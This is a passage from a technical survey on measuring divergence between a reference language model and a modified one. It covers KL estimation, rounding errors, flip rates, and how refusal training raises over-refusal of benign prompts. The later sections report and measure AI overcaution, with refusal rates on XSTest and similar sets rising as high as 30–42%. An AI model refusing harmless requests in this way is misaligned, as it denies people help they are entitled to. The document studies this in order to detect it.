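Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, avoid the bias by computing the top tokens' contribution exactly and adding one token sampled from the rest, weighted by its chance of being drawn. The result is correct on average for any number of top tokens. They suggest adding the sampled token when the tester keeps few top tokens, and considering leaving it out when the tester keeps many, because the noise it adds may then outweigh the bias it removes.

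If storage isn't a problem, there may be no reason to truncate the distribution to the top tokens. In *JuDi* (2026), even the fastest top-token version of KL was 1.8 times slower than KL over the full vocabulary, because finding the top tokens took more time than it saved in arithmetic.

### Models behind an API

An outside tester often reaches a model only through an API, which takes prompts and returns text. OpenAI lists log-probabilities as an optional output of its API, but *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (January 2025) reported that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude services gave none.

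When token probabilities are unavailable, the tester can estimate them by submitting the same prefix many times and counting how often each token comes next. This works fairly well for ranking tokens. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tried it on OLMo-7B, whose real probabilities were available for comparison. The rank correlation between estimated and real probabilities was 0.71 with one sample per prefix, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen.

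Computing KL requires token probabilities, not just a ranking of tokens. If these are estimated from samples, a token that never appears gets a probability of zero, and if the other model produces that token, the estimated KL is infinite. Adding a small amount to every count avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the amount added. Even with exact probabilities, KL is infinite if one service samples from the 20 most likely tokens and the other from the 30 most likely.

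In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) recommend total variation for this situation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, so it always lies between 0 and 1. But it has no chain rule, which Price and colleagues think is largely why KL became the default. For answers of n tokens, with at most K possible tokens at each position, they proved that n/ε² queries are enough to estimate it with an error of ε if the service returns exact probabilities, and n²K/ε² if it returns only text, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For 200-token answers, 20 possible tokens and an error of 0.1, that is about 20,000 queries compared with 80 million.

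### Rounding errors

Software can also miscalculate small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., November 2026) tested PyTorch's two standard KL routines and found widespread errors when the distributions were close together.

When two models are nearly identical, rounding errors may make the computed KL too high, too low or negative, because the positive and negative terms in the KL sum almost cancel. If the models' probabilities differ by about one part in a thousand, these terms are on the order of a thousandth, but their sum is less than a millionth. FP16, a common 16-bit number format, has a rounding error of about one part in 2,000, which is far larger than that sum.

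Yang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and compressed copies of it, using 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. All these results are for the routine `F.kl_div`.

| Compressed copy | True forward KL (nats per token) | Error in FP16 | Error in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, GPTQ method | 0.00045 | −19.0% | 0.0% |
| 8-bit, simple rounding | 0.0018 | −4.4% | 0.0% |
| 4-bit, simple rounding | 0.157 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
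| 3-bit, simple rounding | 0.992 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the GPTQ 8-bit copy, 30% of tokens had a negative KL in FP16. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, leaves the errors in the positive values. Correcting the routine still left an error of +16.5%, because its inputs were already rounded. Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL directly from the logits, the raw scores a model produces before the software turns them into probabilities. In this test, doing the standard calculation in 32-bit numbers (FP32) also fixed the average.

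These errors wouldn't affect a pass mark of 0.1 nats, like the example in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, but they could affect a choice between two very light interventions. `F.kl_div` is also easy to misuse in ways that matter at any size of KL. It takes its arguments in the opposite order to the mathematical notation, so passing the reference first gives reverse KL. Its default "mean" setting divides by both the number of positions and the size of the vocabulary. In FP16, that setting gave exactly zero for both 8-bit copies. The "batchmean" setting avoids the extra division by vocabulary size.

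Measured KL contains some noise even when the arithmetic is correct. Yang and colleagues ran identical weights in BF16, another 16-bit format, first in one full pass and then token by token. The two runs differed by 0.0011 nats per token, more than twice the true KL of the GPTQ 8-bit copy, and their most likely tokens differed at 1.9% of positions. Switching to another implementation of attention, one of the model's main operations, raised the difference to 0.039 nats. A tester can measure this noise by comparing the reference with itself. It also helps to score both models the same way, rather than compare log-probabilities recorded while generating text with those from a later full pass.

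### Three numbers called perplexity

Papers on side effects use the name "perplexity" for at least three numbers, depending on who wrote the text and which model scored it.

| Text | Scoring model | What its logarithm contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Modified model | How poorly the modified model predicts that text |
| Modified model's answers | Reference model | Reverse KL plus the modified model's entropy |
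| Modified model's answers | An outside model | KL from the modified model to the outside model, plus the modified model's entropy |

The usual before-and-after check scores the same text with the reference and the modified model. Subtracting the logarithm of the reference's perplexity from that of the modified model's gives the average of ln(p/q) over the tokens in the text. If the text was sampled from the reference, this is a k1 estimate of forward KL per token. On human text it only approximates the KL, and it is negative if the modified model predicts the text better than the reference does. The approximation can be close. In Yang and colleagues' test, perplexity rose from 11.66 for the original model to 31.14 for the 3-bit copy, an increase of 0.98 in the logarithm, and the KL was 0.99. For the 4-bit copy made by simple rounding, the logarithm rose by 0.13 and the KL was 0.16.

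Scoring the modified model's own answers with the reference is riskier. The logarithm of the perplexity is then the cross-entropy −Σ q · ln p, with p for the reference and q for the modified model as before. Adding and subtracting Σ q · ln q splits it in two:

−Σ q · ln p = Σ q · ln(q/p) − Σ q · ln q

The first term on the right is reverse KL. The second, including its minus sign, is the modified model's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. An intervention can therefore lower this perplexity by making the output less varied, even while moving the model away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every position.

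| Modified model | Entropy | Reverse KL | Cross-entropy | Perplexity under the reference | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (unchanged) | 0.802 | 0 | 0.802 | 2.23 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.029 | 0.927 | 2.53 | 0.027 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always the first token) | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 1.43 | Infinite |

The model that always outputs the first token has the best perplexity of the three, better even than the unchanged model. Its reverse KL is 0.36 nats, and its forward KL is infinite because it never outputs two of the tokens the reference uses. The slightly altered model has the worst perplexity, although it barely differs from the reference.

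Over-refusal can have the same effect. Suppose a modified model gives every benign prompt the same 30-token refusal. The reference might assign the first token a probability of one in 10,000, a negative log-probability of 9.2 nats, and the other 29 tokens much higher probabilities, at 0.2 nats each. The average is 0.5 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.65. If the reference's own answers average 0.8 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.23, the modified model appears to have improved, even though its reverse KL is 15 nats per answer.

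A tester who has both models' probabilities can make the correction by also scoring the modified model's answers with the modified model. Subtracting the logarithm of that perplexity from the logarithm of the reference model's perplexity removes the modified model's entropy and leaves an estimate of reverse KL per token. For the model that always outputs the first token, the estimate is ln 1.43 − ln 1, or 0.36 nats.

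Testers who measure perplexity with an outside model usually want to know whether the answers are still fluent. This perplexity still includes the entropy term, so repetitive text can again score well. The calculation doesn't involve the reference, so the result can't show how far the intervention moved the model. Scoring the reference's answers with the same outside model provides a baseline, but two models with equal perplexities may still give quite different answers.

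## How many decisions a given divergence changes

One way to judge the size of an intervention's forward KL is to count how often the modified model and the reference model disagree about the most likely next token. For compressed models, a forward KL of 0.05 nats per token corresponds to disagreement at roughly 3% to 13% of positions, depending on the model and the text. Total variation, which testers can compute from the same probabilities, gives a much tighter estimate of the disagreement rate. The evidence for both conversions comes from compressed models, and safety interventions may behave differently.

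### Total variation and flips

Total variation at one position is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

In the three-token example, the two models' probabilities differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so total variation is 0.1. If total variation at the first token of an answer is 0.1, the chance that the answer opens with "Sorry" has changed by at most 10 percentage points.

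A flip is a change in the most likely token. The example has no flip, because token A stays in the lead. A smaller change can cause one if the two leading tokens start closer together:

| | Reference | Modified | Forward KL | Total variation | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.10 | No |
| Near tie | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.05 | Yes |

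Neither number is enough to determine whether a particular position flips, but both can help predict the flip rate, the share of positions that flip over a long text. On benchmarks, "flip" usually refers instead to an answer that changes from right to wrong or wrong to right.

### Changed answers behind level accuracy

In a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, compressing Llama2-70b-chat to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, by only 0.78 points. But 5.65% of its answers flipped, about 3.2% from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right.

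Compression changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became correct. Wrong answers changed more often because the model chose them by a smaller margin. The gap in probability between its top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Flips were more common on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps to solve. There, an 8-bit version of Llama2-70b lost 0.3 points of accuracy while 14% of its answers flipped.

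Across models and compression methods, forward KL had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of flips on MMLU, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in exactly the same order. The model with the higher KL therefore usually changed more answers, but the correlation can't be used to predict how many flips a given KL will produce.

### From divergence to flip rate

Felicio worked out that conversion in September 2026, for tokens instead of benchmark answers. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The copies were altered using nine families of methods, including rounding the weights, deleting small weights, removing whole layers and adding random noise. The text came from five collections: maths problems, exam questions, a partly Portuguese mixture of the two, and two sets based on Wikipedia. For each of 54 model-collection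 pairs, Felicio ran the original and altered models on the same text and recorded KL, total variation and flips at every position.

Average total variation was close to the flip rate. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore meant that the most likely token had changed at about 3% of positions.

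For KL, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root:

flip rate ≈ κ · √KL

The factor κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 pairs. These are the flip rates that the two extremes imply:

| Forward KL (nats per token) | Flip rate with the lowest κ | Flip rate with the highest κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.10 | 4.1% | 17.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 28.3% |

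Independent measurements agree fairly well. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for software that runs compressed models, lists KL alongside the share of positions where the two models have the same top token, both measured on text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Forward KL (nats per token) | Flip rate | Flip rate ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0055 | 4.0% | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.013 | 5.3% | 0.47 |
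| Llama 3 8B | 0.031 | 8.1% | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.109 | 14.4% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.445 | 28.9% | 0.43 |

For comparison, Felicio's median factor for real Wikipedia text was 0.46. On such text, a divergence of 0.05 nats changes the top token at about one position in ten.

The spread in κ matters most when a reader compares reports. Felicio took pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the one with the lower divergence also had fewer flips.

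| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL ranks compressed models almost perfectly within a report that uses a single reference and a single set of prompts, but it misorders about one pair in nine across reports.

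### Why the flip rate follows a square root

The software turns a model's logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose an intervention adds a shift Δ to each token's logit, with a different Δ for each token. The modified probability of a token is then its reference probability times e^Δ, rescaled. Putting this into the formula for forward KL gives:

KL = ln(Σ p · e^Δ) − Σ p · Δ

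When the shifts are small, the first term is approximately Σ p · Δ + ½ Var(Δ), where the variance is weighted by the reference probabilities. The average shift Σ p · Δ cancels, which leaves:

KL ≈ ½ Var(Δ)

Doubling every logit shift quadruples the variance, and so quadruples the KL. A flip depends on the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens, and the change in that gap only doubles. The table shows this for the three-token example when an intervention raises only the logit of token B.

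| Shift in B's logit | Movement of the gap between A and B | Total variation | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.0033 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.0138 |

The gap starts at ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, so none of these shifts causes a flip. But a long text also contains near ties. If their gaps are spread evenly close to zero, a shift twice as large closes twice as many of them. Only shifts that narrow the gap can cause a flip, and in Felicio's data a median of 50.4% of shifts near a tie narrowed it. The flip rate is therefore about half the density of near ties times the average size of the shift. That size is proportional to √KL, so the flip rate is too.

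The measured exponents were close to one half. They averaged 0.48 on real Wikipedia text and 0.53 on the maths problems.

When KL falls, the number of changed decisions therefore falls by a smaller proportion. Developers trained some Gemma 3 models to tolerate 4-bit storage. This cut KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary 4-bit compression, but cut the number of changed decisions only to 55–77%.

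The same algebra explains why the logarithm of perplexity rose by about as much as KL in Yang and colleagues' compressed models, as it should whenever the shifts are random and unrelated to the words in the text. But in an experiment with artificial noise, Dutta and colleagues reported that perplexity stayed at 5.70 while KL rose to 5.67 nats. Perplexity can stay level under such noise only if the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the experiment is a poor guide to real models. Shifts that depend on the words can still cancel out, as in the first section's eleven-token text.

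### Why the same KL means more flips in some texts

κ varies mostly because reports average KL over all positions before readers take the square root to convert it. The result therefore depends on how evenly the divergence is spread.

Two 100-token answers can have the same average KL of 0.01 nats per token but different expected numbers of changed tokens. Suppose every token in the first answer has a KL of 0.01, while in the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none. In Felicio's data, total variation was typically about 0.47 times the square root of KL, when averaged position by position. This gives an average total variation of 0.047 for the first answer and 0.009 for the second, so we would expect about five changed tokens in the first and one in the second.

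Maths solutions resemble the second answer, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and the divergence comes from a few. Ordinary prose is closer to the first. Felicio calculates that this kind of unevenness accounts for about 70% of the variation in the conversion factor, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at every position, so its average needs no square root.

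### Where the conversions fail

The square-root rule holds for divergences up to about 0.25 nats per token. Above 1 nat, flips were about 21% more common than the rule predicts. The rule is meaningless for models stored with only 2 bits per weight, which reached 8 to 18 nats and had 94–100% of their top tokens changed. Total variation still worked reasonably well for these models, with ratios at 75–98% of their usual values.

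Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on new text, this time short Python programs. Flips per unit of total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. The relationship between KL and flip rate was less consistent. Within each earlier collection, the nine families of alterations had followed nearly the same curve of flip rate against KL, but on code some families deviated from it by up to 43%. A formula for predicting κ was off by more than its 15% tolerance for five of the eight models.

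In a further test on three new models, 37 of 38 copies made with real compression software or released by developers stayed within the expected range for total variation. Mistral-Nemo was the main exception, with a median ratio of 0.91 on code. When Felicio predicted flips on one collection from flips on another for the same model, the median error was 10–16% with total variation and 34–53% with KL.

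For any change to a model, including a safety intervention, a position can flip only if its total variation is at least half the reference's margin, which is the difference in probability between its two leading tokens. In the three-token example the margin is 0.5, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.25. It follows that, for any margin h, the overall flip rate is at most the share of positions with a margin below h, plus 2 · TV/h, where TV is the average total variation. This limit is loose. If 10% of positions have margins below 0.2 and total variation averages 0.02, it allows a flip rate of 30%, whereas compression would typically produce about 2%. The near-equality of flip rate and total variation therefore depends on how compression disturbs models and does not follow from the mathematics alone.

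### How far apart models usually are

We can also judge a divergence by comparing it with familiar differences between models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated KL from the probabilities that models assigned to 10,000 passages of text. It reported KL in bits per byte, so its unit is different too.

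| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Copies saved 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| Copies saved 1,000 steps apart, early in pretraining | 0.067 |
| Same design and data, different random starting point | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
| Different sizes in the Pythia family | 0.48 |
| Before and after 4-bit compression | 0.49 |
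| Random pairs of the same type, such as two Llama 3 models | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning moved a model a median of 0.40 times the distance between two random models of the same type. The effect varied a great deal, and the mean was 1.5 times that distance.

These figures are not comparable with the flip tables, even after conversion to nats per token. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte comes to 1.2 nats per token. llama.cpp lists 0.0014 for an 8-bit Llama 3 model, nearly a thousand times less. Kishino and colleagues take the difference between two models' log-probabilities for each whole passage and estimate KL as half the variance of that difference across passages. Small differences that run in the same direction through a passage add up before the calculation squares them, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Their scale is useful for comparing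 values obtained by their method.

### Displacement and direction

Two interventions can change nearly the same share of decisions but have opposite effects on accuracy. Felicio gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, in which two methods of deleting weights produced the same KL on maths problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

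In June 2026, Nikolić and colleagues tested their 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialised for code, on coding, maths, instruction following, tool use and general knowledge. Versions with higher KL tended to have lower average scores, but this link disappeared among the versions closest to the original.

| Rank correlation of KL with | Qwen | Devstral |
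|---|---|---|
| Average score, all versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Average score, versions close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Number of changed answers, versions close to the original | +0.94 | +0.55 |
| Share of changes that were improvements, versions close to the original | −0.14 | −0.41 |

"Close to the original" meant a KL of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. The researchers had chosen these cut-offs partly because the correlation was weak below them, which would make its collapse less surprising. They therefore repeated the analysis on every version that kept at least 99% of the original's score, whatever its KL, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. Fourteen variants of the measurement, including perplexity and agreement on the top token, gave similar results. Each group had only 16 to 22 versions, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

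Their explanation separates the number of changed answers from the direction of the changes. On a benchmark with N questions:

new score = old score + changed answers · (2f − 1) / N

Here f is the share of the changed answers that went from wrong to right. If 20 answers out of 200 change, the score stays level when f is 0.5, falls by 5 points when f is 0.25, and rises by 2 points when f is 0.6. KL tracked the number of changes well, at least for Qwen, but was little help in predicting f until the damage was severe.

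Of the 28 Qwen versions, the one with the highest average score, 0.731, had a KL of 0.0504 nats. The version with the lowest KL, 0.0082 nats, scored 0.724. At least on those tests, a KL of 0.05 nats did not indicate lost ability.

Measuring KL on the test answers themselves helped little. On a coding benchmark, typical KL was only 8–22% higher on the problems that a version failed than on those it passed. When exactly one of two versions solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

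### Whether the conversions apply to safety interventions

All the conversions above from divergence to flips come from compression and similar disturbances. Such disturbances shift logits in a generic direction, much as random noise would, and narrow the gap between the leading tokens about as often as they widen it. Felicio found that random noise alone matched the ratio of flips to total variation within about 4%, and warned that fine-tuning would need a separate check.

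A safety intervention pushes towards particular tokens. Suppose, to invent a case, that a reference model opens every answer to a benign prompt with "Sure" 90% of the time and almost never with "Sorry". Two strengths of refusal training then change the opening token as follows:

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Other tokens | Total variation | Forward KL | Flip rate at the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
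| Reference | 0.9 | about 0 | 0.1 | | | |
| Weaker training | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0% |
| Stronger training | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 100% |

The ratio of flipped decisions to total variation jumps from 0 to 2 because every prompt moves the same way and crosses the tie at the same time. Real prompts vary, so the ratio would change more gradually, but there is no reason to expect it to be near 1.

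Averaging over tokens would also hide the weaker training's refusals. If the answers have 200 tokens and only the opening changes, forward KL is 0.003 nats per token, which is small by compression standards.

*Sparse but Critical* used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, and found that reinforcement learning on maths also concentrates its changes in a few tokens. More than 98% of positions had almost no divergence under one training method, and more than 83% under another. Where the models differed substantially, the trained model's top token had also ranked first before training in only about 30% of cases.

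The researchers then had the first method's model write solutions to competition problems, but replaced its tokens with the original model's where the two diverged most. Replacing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per solution, cut accuracy from 25.5% to about 8%, the original model's level. Supervised fine-tuning, which many developers use for refusal training, spread its changes more widely.

A direct test would apply the same measurements to safety interventions:

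1. Start from one reference model and make copies with several strengths of refusal training and of a steering vector, covering roughly 0.001 to 0.25 nats on benign prompts. As controls, make compressed copies and copies with random noise in their weights.
2. Have the reference answer a set of benign prompts, and score every copy on those answers. At each position, record KL, total variation, whether the top token flipped, and whether the gap between the two leading tokens narrowed.
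3. Before looking at the results, set the criteria. For example, flips per unit of total variation should lie between 0.89 and 1.29, and flip rates at a given KL should differ from the controls' by no more than the controls differ among themselves.
4. Analyse the first few tokens of each answer separately, then repeat the test on other models and prompt sets.

If the square-root rule fails, measuring the gap would help explain why. If an intervention narrows the gap in far more or far fewer than half of near ties, it is pushing the model in a consistent direction, and the argument behind the rule no longer applies. An output filter doesn't need this test because it doesn't change the model's logits.

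A tester who can run both models can count the changed decisions directly, which takes no more computation than measuring KL. Only readers who have just a published KL need to estimate the number of changed decisions from it, and they shouldn't use the compression figures to do so until someone runs this test on safety interventions.

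## Measuring refusal training

After refusal training, the first few tokens of a model's answer usually determine whether it refuses. Averaging divergence over the whole answer can therefore hide a large rise in over-refusal. If a model that refused 1% of benign prompts starts refusing 5%, the divergence over a 400-token answer is only about 0.0001 nats per token. Testers can detect the rise by examining KL at each position, computing the KL of the choice between refusing and answering, or counting refusals.

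### How the first few tokens decide a refusal

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two assistant models 1,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to the ordinary instructions and in more than 20% of answers to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

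Those opening words largely determine what follows. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they began the model's answers with the opening of a refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings more likely.

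Qi and colleagues also measured how the KL divergence between a pretrained model and its safety-trained chat version varies over the course of a harmful answer. They used answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote to the same requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Because the prompts were harmful, this measures the intended effect of safety training, not its cost. Some of the early divergence also comes from learning to answer as an assistant, since Lin and colleagues found the same early concentration on ordinary prompts.

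Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People don't normally write examples in which an answer starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuations that would earn a penalty. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also report that safety training barely changes later positions. Another version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive more of the training signal.

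Newer training methods can move the change further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, its staged training suppressed tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before deciding whether to refuse. KL between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token marking the decision, and then faded. Both versions diverged sharply from the base model starting at the first token, because they begin with an assessment while the base model answers immediately. Testers of such models need to find the decision token, which may come long after the opening.

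### When refusals rise from 1% to 5%

Suppose refusal training raises the chance of a refusal on every benign prompt from 1% to 5%, and nothing else changes. Refusals keep their old wording, and so do ordinary answers. All the divergence then comes from the choice between the two:

reverse KL = 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041 nats

Forward KL is even smaller, at 0.025 nats. Averaged over a 400-token answer, the reverse KL is about 0.0001 nats per token. Yang and colleagues found ten times as much divergence between two runs of identical weights, so a tester could easily mistake the change for noise.

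The modified model refuses harmless requests five times as often, but other averages also show little or no change. The flip rate is zero because an ordinary opening is still the most likely one. When both models score the reference model's ordinary answers, the modified model's perplexity is about 0.01% higher.

The divergence also depends on how the extra refusals are distributed across prompts. Suppose instead that the modified model refuses four in every 100 prompts 99% of the time and behaves as before on the other 96. The overall refusal rate is again about 5%, but the average reverse KL is 0.18 nats per answer, more than four times as high. Someone whose work involves those four prompts can almost never use the model for them, so the higher value reflects a difference that matters to users.

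### KL at each position

If the first token determines whether the model refuses, a plot of KL by position shows 0.041 nats at that token and zero afterwards. But refusals and ordinary answers may share their first word. Suppose every refusal opens with "I cannot", and one in five ordinary answers also opens with "I". Then only 0.003 nats of the reverse KL falls on the first token, and 0.038 falls on the second. Testers should therefore add up the KL over the first several positions.

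Testers should also sample the answers. If a tester saves only the reference model's most likely answer, and that answer opens with "Here", the test never compares how the two models continue from "I". It would record the 0.003 nats but miss the rest of the divergence.

Some tokens may have a high KL only because they tend to come early. To correct for this, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a symmetric version of KL over the first 512 tokens of 500 answers to harmful prompts. For each type of token, it subtracted the average KL at the positions where that token appeared from the token's own KL. The remainder is the part of the divergence that position doesn't account for.

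Much of the divergence is not clearly related to safety, even on harmful prompts. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that was instructed to refuse. The model without the instruction wrote the answers, and both copies scored them. About 8% of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the KL. The paper counted one of these high-KL positions as safety-critical if, for example, the instruction changed the most likely token from "The" to "But" or from "make" to "check", or if either copy's most likely token was a word like "illegal".

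| Tokens | Share of high-KL positions | Share of the KL at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | 29.0% | 48.3% |
| Other | 71.0% | 51.7% |

The other positions included punctuation, words specific to the task, and places where both copies had the same top token but different confidence in it. Over whole answers during training, safety-critical tokens accounted for only 7.3% of the KL. This figure averages over the run, so it may be lower partly because the model had already learned to match the instructed copy on those tokens. The classification relies on word lists, so all these shares are approximate.

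Liu and colleagues then tested whether the other tokens mattered. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the instructed copy, once on every token and once on only the safety-critical ones, which cut the number of training tokens per answer from 654 to 9. The model's success rate at resisting harmful requests averaged 83.5% with all tokens and 89.2% with the selected ones. Its average reasoning score was slightly higher too, at 61.2 versus 60.5, though still below the original model's 62.8. Most of the tokens that contributed to the KL were therefore unnecessary to make the model safer.

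### KL of the choice to refuse

A tester can separate the choice to refuse from changes in wording. If the reference refuses with probability a and the modified model with probability b, the chain rule gives:

whole-answer reverse KL = KL of the choice + b · (KL between refusals) + (1 − b) · (KL between ordinary answers)

KL of the choice = b · ln(b/a) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

If the training also changes the style of ordinary answers and adds 1 nat to the whole-answer KL, the total in the 1%-to-5% example becomes 1.04 nats. The choice of whether to refuse still contributes 0.041 nats.

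| Refusals of benign prompts | KL of the choice (nats) | Per token, over 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.041 | 0.0001 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.144 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8% to 32% | 0.924 | 0.0023 |

The last row uses real refusal rates, which *ThinkSafe* reports for Qwen3-4B on XSTest before and after training on immediate refusals. The model went from almost never refusing these safe prompts to refusing a third of them, but the per-token KL of that change is close to the 0.0018 nats that Yang and colleagues measured for simple 8-bit compression. Because the calculation uses overall rates, it gives a minimum for the KL. The average KL is higher if the refusals are concentrated on certain prompts, as in the example of four prompts in 100.

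The most direct way to estimate a and b is to sample several responses to each prompt and label each as a refusal or an answer. Adding up the probabilities of typical refusal words near the start of the response takes less compute. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) did this for diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On benign prompts, the 95th percentile of the total was 0.0059 for one model and 0.0022 for another. The lists of refusal words included "sorry" and "cannot", but also "information", "but" and "provide", which appear in many ordinary answers. Complete openings such as "I cannot help" are less ambiguous.

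*SafeSteer* (2026) restricts reverse KL to a set of safety-related tokens in training, so that the penalty doesn't affect the rest of the vocabulary. As a measurement, a sum over only some of the tokens can be misleading because it can be negative, which a true KL never is. For example, if the probability of "Sorry" falls from 5% to 1%, its term is −0.016 nats. Grouping all the other tokens into one additional outcome makes the sum a true KL and gives the formula for the choice.

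### Counting refusals

Counting refusals of benign prompts measures over-refusal directly. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, a rise from 1% to 5% would mean about 12 refusals instead of two or three. With one answer per prompt, that difference is about 2.6 standard errors. OKTest, FalseReject and OR-Bench also test for over-refusal.

Sun and colleagues used three such sets to test versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The table includes two earlier training datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, and their own method, SAVeR².

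| Safety training | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | FalseReject refusals | Harmful requests resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without benign examples | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with benign examples | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1% |

The full SAVeR² method raised the average refusal rate on the three sets from 4.7% to 22.3%, but KL on general prompts was very low, and the model's average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Both results suggested that the method did little harm, because neither set of prompts resembled the requests the model had begun to refuse.

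Refusal rates also vary widely between studies. Three groups used XSTest to test the effect of STAR-1 training on this model. Sun and colleagues found a refusal rate of 30% and Liu and colleagues found 34.4%, but *ThinkSafe* reports only 2.4%. *ThinkSafe* used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and counted refusals with the WildGuard classifier. Either choice might explain part of the gap. A refusal rate is therefore most useful for comparing models that the same researchers trained and tested in the same way.

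The tool used to count refusals can introduce errors. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with a search for typical refusal phrases in the answers of fine-tuned Gemma models. Llama Guard usually gave lower over-refusal rates. It judges whether content is safe, so it can miss refusals of harmless requests, which are themselves safe content. Phrase matching misses refusals with unusual wording.

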